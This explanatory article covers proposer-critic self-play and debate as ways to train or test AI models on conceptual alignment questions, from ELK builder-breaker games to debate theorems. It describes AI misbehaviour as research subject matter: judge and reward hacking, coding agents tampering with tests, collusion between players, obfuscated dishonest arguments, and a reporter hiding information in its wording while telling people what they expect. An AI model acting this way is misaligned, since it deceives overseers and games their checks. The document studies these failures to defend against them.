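# AI self-play between proposer and critic models on conceptual alignment problems

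## The game, and why conceptual alignment questions need one

Proposer-critic self-play trains or tests AI models through argument. One model, the proposer, answers a question. Another, the critic, looks for flaws in the answer. A judge, either a person or a third model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer stands. Researchers have tried the game mainly on mathematics and computer code, where they can check which model was right. Several of them hope to use it in AI alignment, where some questions have no answer key.

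### Conceptual questions in alignment research

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* defines alignment for general readers as the challenge of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. The term concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morality. A system that tries to obey but isn't capable enough to succeed is still aligned, and so is one that runs a phishing attack for a scammer who asked for it. AI companies increasingly expect to hand alignment research over to AI models, because models that help build their own successors could outpace human researchers.

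How much alignment work a model can take over depends on the kind of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments, direct work on making a particular system more aligned, and conceptual research, which is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the field is aiming for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Models already do well at some of the empirical work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These failures already had public benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score), so the agents could measure whether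 a change had helped. But somebody first had to decide what counts as deception in a model and whether a given test captures it. Cotton-Barratt groups the design of such tests with conceptual work for the purposes of automation, although in practice experimenters usually do it.

A working definition comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. A question is conceptual, roughly, if it meets two conditions:

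- nobody has realistic access to a true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving the question;
- people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Whether humans have free will meets both. Whether a chemical compound can cause cancer does not, because scientists broadly agree on what sort of study would settle it, even though the work may be expensive and take years. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, a mathematician can prove that a set of axioms is contradictory, but whether an axiom captures what people mean by fairness can only be argued. Alignment includes both kinds too. Researchers can show by experiment that a training method makes a model lie less often on a test, but they have to argue about whether a good result on that test gives any reason to trust a far more capable future model, since that model does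 not exist yet.

### Why training by reward needs a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires only a way to recognise success, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. For some tasks a machine can recognise success, by comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key or by running the model's code against tests. In the training loop that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises, one model writes a small program and an input for it, a computer runs the program, and a second model has to work out the output. Running the program provides the ground truth for each new exercise, a correct answer that doesn't depend on either model's opinion.

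Even here, the checker covers only part of what developers want. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a coding agent can pass its tests by tampering with them, and that code that passes may still be hard to maintain. They call tasks with automatic verification crisp and the rest fuzzy, and give open-ended research as an example of an entirely fuzzy task.

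Conceptual questions have no scoring rule, and this probably affects what models are good at. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe that AI training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues asked models to rate critiques of philosophical positions, with and without the extended "thinking" that had brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding. Thinking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the difference was generally small. Their best guess was that developers train this skill on problems with easily checked answers and that it does not carry over. This is still a guess, and it concerns models from 2025. Models have also improved despite the lack of a scoring rule, with scores on the newer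 index rising roughly linearly since late 2024.

Developers can put a language model in the checker's place and use its verdict as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its weakness, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, is that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including whatever the judge wrongly approves of. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what the designers wanted. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. They propose using a critic to prevent it.

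There is a further reason to use a game for conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can evaluate an argument more easily than the conclusion it bears on, especially when they see what the argument is answering. For example, nobody can certify utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks actions by the total well-being they produce, as true or false. But suppose Alice proposes it and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice left the matter open, and nearly irrelevant if she restricted her theory to finite cases.

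The support for this view is modest. Cooper and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify theoretically, and point instead to philosophy, where few of the big debates have ever ended but both sides often agree that certain arguments are important. The game also assumes that judging arguments well leads to better conclusions. In support, they note that people typically weigh arguments before reaching conclusions, but this doesn't show that the practice is reliable.

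### One round, step by step

In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a version of the game that used mathematics problems. Their rules transfer easily to an invented alignment question: how could developers catch a model that deceives them on tasks too hard for people to check?

The proposer opens with a plan to run two copies of the model on every task and accept only answers on which both agree, since a deceptive copy could not rely on the other giving the same false answer.

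The critic then critiques the proposer's solution. The two are copies with the same weights, so they have the same aims and blind spots. Given the same task, they could tell the same lie without communicating, so their agreement is not evidence of honesty. Kenton and colleagues tried two instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

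Some versions of the game allow a rebuttal before the verdict. In the rebuttal, the proposer might amend the plan by replacing the second copy with a model that another company trained on different data.

The judge now reads the proposal, the critique and any rebuttal, but not the players' private reasoning, and decides whether the proposal stands. It has to consider whether different data would produce different aims, and whether an amended plan should get credit for surviving an objection that defeated the original. The critic's point about identical weights would not have applied if the proposer had specified a differently trained model from the start. Cooper and colleagues believe people can make this kind of judgement about how arguments fit together.

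Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for eight independent votes to reduce the effect of chance. The proposer's reward *r* is the fraction of votes that favour its plan, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If three of the eight votes favour the plan, the proposer gets 0.375 and the critic gets 0.625. Apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format and length, the two rewards add up to one, so the game is constant-sum and one player's gain is the other's loss. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the proposal it defends.

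Self-play trains models by having them play against each other or against copies of themselves. Kenton and colleagues use a single model as both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Rewards from both roles update the same weights, while the judge stays fixed. As the model gets better at finding flaws, weak proposals that used to pass begin to fail, so the human designers do not have to invent harder tests. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and that the critic need not be truthful as long as its attacks push the proposer towards sound work.

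In the mathematical version, the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct and disregards the quality of the reasoning. The judge can't do this in the invented example, because a plan for catching deceptive models has no final answer to compare with a correct one, and most of its value is in its reasoning. A verdict in the plan's favour means that this critic found nothing that persuaded this judge.

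### Training signal and evaluation score

Developers could use the results of the game as a training signal, where the reward changes a model's weights, or as an evaluation score, where a number such as the win rate measures how good a model is at a kind of work. The game could serve either purpose and fail at the other.

A training signal mostly has to rank attempts correctly. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so adding a fixed amount to every reward changes nothing. A harsh judge that rejects nearly everything can still help train the proposer if it rejects the worse proposals more often, but its verdicts would be a badly misleading measure of quality. Win rates in self-play are also hard to interpret because the opponent changes during training. A proposer that wins half its rounds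 both at the start and at the end may have improved a great deal, against a critic that improved equally. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues on mathematics, in which the judge's verdicts were useful for training but unreliable as a measure of quality. The proposer's accuracy rose during training even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

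The opposite case is a judge that rates ordinary work well but fails when other models are trained against it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes a judge trained on expert ratings of critiques in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Its ratings came closer to the experts' on critiques it had not seen, which is what an evaluator needs. Its developers still expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when other models are trained to get high ratings from it, because that training would reward them for exploiting the judge's mistakes, and existing critiques weren't written to do that.

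A judge can also fail at both jobs at once. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers that passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but a hidden check against the true answers showed that accuracy stayed near 0.20. Nobody could have run that check on a conceptual question. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason. The setup also had no critic, so the result shows the problem a critic is meant to reduce, but not whether a critic reduces it.

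### Other ways for the game to fail

Like the proposer, the critic can hack the judge. Adding players also creates risks such as collusion, in which the proposer and critic both gain reward at the expense of the game's purpose. For instance, they might settle on weak objections that the proposer can easily answer. Under a strict constant-sum rule, both can't gain at once, so the risk comes from extra reward terms or from aims the models already have. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win.

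Mode collapse occurs when a model's output narrows to a few repeated kinds of proposal or objection. A critic might learn that "this rests on an unstated assumption" works against almost any plan, and stop raising more specific objections. *When Debate Fails* reports a related breakdown in a trained debate game on tasks with checkable answers. The players either exploited weaknesses in the model that assessed the claims or settled into exchanges that carried no information.

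### Indirect evidence

No published experiment appears to have trained a proposer and a critic against each other on conceptual alignment questions. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes optimising models against such a judge as a natural next step, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave fuzzy tasks to future work. Researchers have deliberately started with easier tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* includes research proposals in its long-term motivation but reports experiments on code and logic puzzles, because researchers who started with proposals could not tell whether the judge's labels were right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a source of training rewards, adds that a method that doesn't improve performance on verifiable tasks will almost certainly not improve it on fuzzy ones. Failure on code would therefore be strong evidence against the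 game, but success on code would not show that it works on conceptual questions.

The available evidence therefore comes from related work. Alignment researchers play both roles themselves in the builder-breaker method. Game theory predicts what ideal players would learn under given rules, and experiments on mathematics and code show what real models learn. Expert ratings of conceptual arguments can be used to test the judge. Only the builder-breaker method and the expert ratings deal directly with conceptual questions, and neither involves training two models against each other.

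## How alignment researchers play both roles themselves

Alignment researchers also use the proposer-critic game to organise their thinking, without training any models. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might stop an AI system from deceiving people and resisting correction, and trying to tell a plausible story about how the algorithm fails. Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this routine into a game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a small group working on alignment theory. They call the proposer the "builder" and the critic the "breaker".

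### One exchange, move by move

The game in the report concerns an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose results look best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, so that the video still looked fine. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

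The proposer first suggests giving the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the same internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened. They would hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

The critic replies with a test case. Suppose the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but the two networks contain different variables. The predictor's network might record what is at every point in space, while the human one has a single variable for the diamond's location. The proposer wants a "direct translator", which works out the diamond's location from the predictor's variables. But training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what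 a person would conclude from the actions and the video alone, and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and score the same. If a person labelled an example wrongly, the human simulator would score higher, because it would copy the mistake. In the hard cases, the human simulator says the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

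The proposer repairs the plan by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks to check only for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, so training favours the direct translator.

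The critic answers with a better simulator that imitates a person checking all hundred vulnerabilities. It matches the operator's labels because a person could still think of the operator's trick. It can miss tampering that the predictor failed to recognise, but the direct translator would miss that too. But a far more capable system might attack the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and this reporter would label the diamond safe.

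The next proposal uses AI assistants to teach the operator more science. The critic replies that ordinary training may discover facts with less compute than any process people can follow, so the operator would still miss some facts with the same compute. None of the repairs solves the problem, but each one forces the critic to make a stronger assumption. The first counterexample assumed only that an observer overlooks things, and the latest assumes that some knowledge takes too much compute for people to acquire.

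The human simulator is also an objection to automating the game. A proposer trained on a judge's votes could learn to simulate the judge, which is one way judge hacking can happen.

### Any coherent counterexample counts

The critic's scenario does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but a predictor that reasoned like a Bayes net would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Under their rules, a strategy that fails in that scenario has lost. The proposer can defend the strategy by asking for more details and showing that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would produce the honest reporter.

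Christiano describes one of his own stories that failed this test. He had imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He dropped the story, but then found that his original objection still held with a less detailed simulation that was also unlike the way people think.

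The worst-case rule makes the judge's task much simpler, because the judge has to decide only whether one scenario is internally consistent and whether the plan fails in it. Without the rule, the judge would have to estimate what future models will be like and how likely each kind of failure is. The rule also helps the critic, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice.

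For ELK, Christiano and colleagues set an even narrower test. The critic has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows this. For instance, the model might correctly predict the visible effects of a theft while denying that a theft took place.

Christiano and colleagues report that they very rarely argue about whether a counterexample defeats a strategy. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, values the rule because quick refutations offer some protection against what he calls "fake progress". Alignment theory has no natural feedback, so a researcher can easily spend years on such work. These are enthusiasts' impressions, and nobody has compared the method with other ways of working. Agreement is also easier in ELK because whether a diamond is in a room has a clear answer. Researchers deciding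 what should count as deception in a model often argue about the borderline cases that the ELK rules set aside.

Even with the rule, someone has to decide what is plausible. Christiano compares his method with theoretical computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify the points and edges of that graph. He takes some comfort from the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions.

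The easier verdict, whether a strategy survives every counterexample, is also less informative. A strategy that fails in an improbable scenario may still work in practice, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the simple opening strategy would. By early 2022 they could break every strategy they had thought of. If they had scored each one by whether it survived, all would have scored zero, and a model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every attempt.

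### Sorting 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to play the proposer. An entry had to handle every counterexample described so far, so that the critic "would need to specify something new" to break it, but it did not have to solve the problem. The rules listed nine features of difficult cases. In one, the system can predict what people will believe about a question before it has worked out the true answer. If the centre posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle it too.

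According to its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No proposal won the top award of $50,000, which the centre had offered for an approach it had not considered that either was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

The centre grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families by the counterexamples that showed how they could fail. In one popular family, developers would reward the reporter for giving answers that a second AI finds useful, since the truth about the vault ought to be more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs about it. In the first counterexample, the reporter passes information to the second AI through its choice of words while still telling people what they expect to hear. The centre thought the reporter could almost always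 do this, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals with this flaw.

Other entrants blocked the trick by stripping out differences in wording and requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. The critic could break these proposals only by assuming that the reporter could hide information in invented details nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The centre considered this a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes.

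The contest therefore produced something closer to a graded score, based on how much the critic had to assume. An automated game could use a similar score, but its judge would have to tell a new counterexample from an old one in a new form, which even the centre found hard. Its counterexample to one group of proposals was not technically the same as one in the original report but had an identical structure, and the centre was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. The centre was both critic and judge, so no independent party checked whether its counterexamples worked.

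Most entries explored approaches that the centre had already considered, and different people's proposals converged more than it had expected. A large group of proposers, human or artificial, may produce far fewer distinct approaches than it has members.

### The game as cooperation

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, who won one of the prizes, thinks the method is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski (2022) finds it more fruitful to treat the game as cooperative than as a contest with a winner. Both players are trying to map the space of possible plans. The critic is mainly responsible for not accepting a plan that would fail, and the proposer for not discarding one that would work.

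On this view, a good critic looks for counterexamples that target a proposal's central idea and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator is a good example because it is a problem for almost any scheme that trains a model on human judgements. Demski also sees a use for minor technical objections. A critic who has a fatal objection should raise it, so a minor one suggests that the plan is plausible as a sketch and that the proposer should now work it out in detail.

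Demski also allows a version of the game in which probability matters. Suppose a plan depends on at least one of several coin flips coming up heads. The critic can object that they might all come up tails. With ten flips, the chance of this is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe. With billions of flips, the players can ignore it. The proposer has to state the assumption that makes a counterexample improbable, and the players then assess that assumption. They also have to consider whether there are many similar counterexamples, which together might be too probable to dismiss.

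The rewards that Kenton and colleagues used on mathematics problems do not encourage this kind of criticism. Given the same votes, their critic gets the same reward for finding a slip in one solution as for raising an objection that rules out a whole family of solutions. The rewards also encourage a critic with only a minor objection to exaggerate it. Designers could move closer to Demski's version by rewarding both roles for a useful exchange, but this would make collusion possible.

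### Contorted solutions

In the comments on Demski's post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects that the game leads people to take one speculative danger after another for granted. They end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", out of touch with the real problem. His example is a model that first learns by imitation and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. A critic can object that the model might come to understand its training process and pursue the reward instead of the diamond. In Turner's experience, people then conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work and start designing complicated alternatives. He would rather they asked under what conditions the model would learn the wrong thing, and ran experiments to find out.

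Demski replied that the game is a form of heuristic search. The players keep rough estimates of how promising each approach is, and return to one they had set aside if the others prove less promising than expected. The proposer can answer the critic with arguments like Turner's, or test the disputed assumption. Turner accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. They still disagreed about experiments, because Demski doubts that researchers can learn much about far more capable models by observing today's.

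Demski's reply defends his own version of the game better than the centre's. Under the worst-case rule, a proposer gains nothing by showing experimentally that a scenario is rare, because rare scenarios still count. The proposer still has to design around each one, and doing so repeatedly could produce the contorted plans that Turner describes. Anyone automating the game would also have to choose whether the judge accepts any coherent counterexample or weighs probabilities. Accepting any coherent counterexample makes the judge's job easier but trains proposers to defend against remote possibilities, while weighing probabilities requires the estimates that the worst-case rule avoids.

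The Alignment Research Center's later work does not settle the dispute. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the centre in 2026, describes an agenda built around a different technical problem, estimating from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically.

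### Honest players with a shared background

People can use this division of labour on conceptual questions, and outsiders can learn it well enough to make moves that experts find new. But human players usually want to know the answer. Christiano gave up his story about the atomic simulation because he noticed the contradiction himself, and he lost nothing by admitting it. A critic trained on the judge's votes would lose reward by pointing out such a contradiction and gain reward by wording the story so that the judge missed it.

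Human players also rely on knowledge they share with whoever is judging. Christiano and colleagues rarely spell out a strategy or a counterexample in full, because they can usually tell who would win if they did. They compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, confident that they could formalise it if necessary. This can fail even between people. When Karnofsky read a draft of their report, he asked why some very basic steps would not solve the problem. They had expected readers to see the flaws for themselves, and added an explanation because he asked. A model that judges a finished transcript has to fill such gaps on its own. If it lacks the background to do so, it cannot distinguish an objection that an expert could complete from one that only sounds plausible.

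## What theory says the players learn: debate and prover-verifier games compared

The game's rules have to reward the models for good answers. Theorists assess a set of rules by looking for its equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which neither player could increase its reward by changing only its own strategy. If the proposer answers well at every equilibrium, training that comes close to an equilibrium has some chance of producing a good proposer.

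### The game as a formula

Let *J*(*a*, *c*) be the judge's score for proposal *a* after reading critique *c*, where 1 means that the proposal certainly stands and 0 that it certainly falls. Under the rules that Kenton and colleagues used, the proposer earns *J* and the critic earns 1 − *J*. The critic reads the proposal before replying, so a perfect critic chooses the critique that brings the score down furthest. A perfect proposer expects this and chooses the proposal whose lowest score is highest:

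max over *a* of [ min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*) ]

For the earlier question of how to catch a model that deceives its developers, suppose there are only three possible plans and three possible critiques. The scores in this example are invented.

| Plan | "Identical models tell identical lies" | "Nobody could tell whether this plan had failed" | "The second company copied the first one's training data" | Lowest score |
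|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two copies of one model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Compare models that two companies trained on separate data | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Watch the model closely and step in if it seems deceptive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The proposer chooses the second plan because even the best critique leaves it with 0.6. The critique about copied data is false because the plan requires the companies to collect their data separately, and the judge mostly sees this.

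Suppose the judge believes the false critique and gives the second plan 0.2 instead of 0.6, while the other eight scores stay the same. The second plan's lowest score is now 0.2, so the proposer does better with the third plan, which scores 0.3. The third plan is too vague to be very useful, but it doesn't mention a second company, so the critic has no such detail to lie about. A proposer trained in this game would learn to leave details out.

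A single misjudged objection can also change the result in the proposer's favour. If the judge did not understand why identical models tell identical lies, and gave the first plan 0.8 instead of 0.1 against that critique, the first plan would win the original game.

If every score the judge gives is within ε of the correct score, the chosen plan's true lowest score is at most 2ε below the best available. But this guarantee requires the judge to be that accurate on every critique the critic could write. A judge that scores 99 per cent of ordinary critiques correctly doesn't meet this requirement, and training rewards the critic for finding the other 1 per cent. Kenton and colleagues think moving second gave their critic a clear advantage, because it could fit its attack to a solution that was already fixed.

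### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the best-known theory of such games. In its zero-sum game, two models see a question and each states an answer, though their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, without ever listing all the merits of both places. The debate follows one branch of a huge tree of possible arguments, but the judge can treat the result as evidence about the whole tree, because a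 strong player would have taken a better branch if there were one. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If a single model proposes answers and the program only has to check them, it can handle the larger class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Adding a critic gives questions of the form "is there a proposal *x* such that, for every critique *y*, the judge accepts?" This is the formula above with every score either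 0 or 1. Each further round extends the class. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A weak judge can settle a large question, such as how many prime numbers are below a billion. The proposer states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the count for the whole range is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the critic points to that half. The proposer then splits it in the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A proposer that started with a false count loses, and the judge has only had to do some addition and one easy test.

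The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. It assumes players with unlimited computing power, since the critic has to identify which half contains the error. It also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and whose rules suit the problem. It doesn't show that a person could be that judge. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to find out whether people judge well enough. They also had no proof that nearly optimal play is nearly honest, or that training would converge. For instance, two honest models might lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them could then win for a while by lying again.

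"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misstate their values, so the judge always had some facts that neither player could dispute.

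### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real players have limited computing power, which a dishonest player can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

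The standard example is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which would take far too much computation to find. A dishonest player claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest player knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest player then splits the chosen range into ten more, and the process repeats. The debate will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will rule for the dishonest player.

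Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest player could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find an error therefore means little. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that subclaim with further subclaims of the same kind. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

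A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and a single error could ruin them too. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to how experts know things. An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer from long experience, yet unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson who checked every step. Much of an alignment researcher's judgement is probably like this.

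One response is to make the proposer write out the whole argument. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the proposer does this in steps that a person could judge, the critic points to one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The player arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even if it can do little more computation than the task requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where the judge might have to decide only whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. The drawback is that a model may reach its answer by shortcuts no person could follow, and an argument in steps a person could judge could be too long to write. Breaking the argument down only where the critic asks would shorten it, but would also make obfuscated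 arguments possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the critic an easier job. The proposer, called the prover, answers the question. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the error.

1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims and commits itself on whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
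2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol compares what these new probabilities imply about the current claim with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains if it predicted the direction of the discrepancy, and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

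Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator replies that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and that one of them is false, so the main claim fails. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 90 per cent is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. It can gain on average only if it knows something about the subclaims that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

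The honest prover now has a problem, because an estimator could defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors that flip the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε, in any pattern, change the main conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ therefore means a robust argument. For example, a claim might be true if most published studies support it. If two-thirds of the studies do, errors would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to change the result, and ρ is 4. If only 50 studies out of 99 do, overturning any one of those 50 is enough, and ρ is 50. In a proof with *q* steps that all have to be right, ρ is *q*.

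For a debate with *d* levels, the main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that has a ρ-stable decomposition and knows the answers to its subclaims can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, using comparable computing power, that limits the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. Lying therefore reduces the prover's reward. The second part holds even if the prover's argument is unstable, so instability makes the protocol reject some true claims but does not reward false ones.

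Several qualifications matter for training. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but gives developers no way to build one. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later fixed by changing the definition of stability.

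*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits with simpler rules. The critic may either show that the proposer's decomposition is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate at once, or choose a subclaim to examine further. If the proposer falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support its claim, it must have misrepresented at least a quarter of the studies it counts as supporting. A critic that picks one of the studies counted as supporting at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie. Ten independent tries catch it about 94 per cent of the time. The chances multiply across levels, so with three levels a single debate has only about a one in 64 chance of exposing the lie.

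Honesty is then each player's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the class of problems they study, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns a yes or no. To go further, theorists would have to make assumptions about how human judgements relate to one another.

### Learning an unknown judge

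In these proofs the players already know how the judge will decide, but a model in training has to work this out from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In each round the players receive a new question, propose an answer, debate it and see the verdict, but never the true answer. They know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers the proposer gives.

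In some constructed cases, players that try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while players that cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic raises objections in good faith, choosing those that reveal most about the judge. This result gives some formal support to Demski's view of builder-breaker as a joint search, but it does not show how to train such a critic. The players' shared goal is to make fewer mistakes, and developers cannot reward that without true answers, because they cannot count the mistakes.

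Wrong verdicts also do more harm in debate than wrong labels do in standard online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess. There, a good algorithm's error rate eventually falls to about the fraction of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues show that debate has no such guarantee. For any constant *d* above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where *k* wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10 and the judge errs a hundred times, the learner makes on the order of a thousand mistakes. These are worst cases, and learners may make fewer mistakes on typical problems.

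### Prover-verifier games

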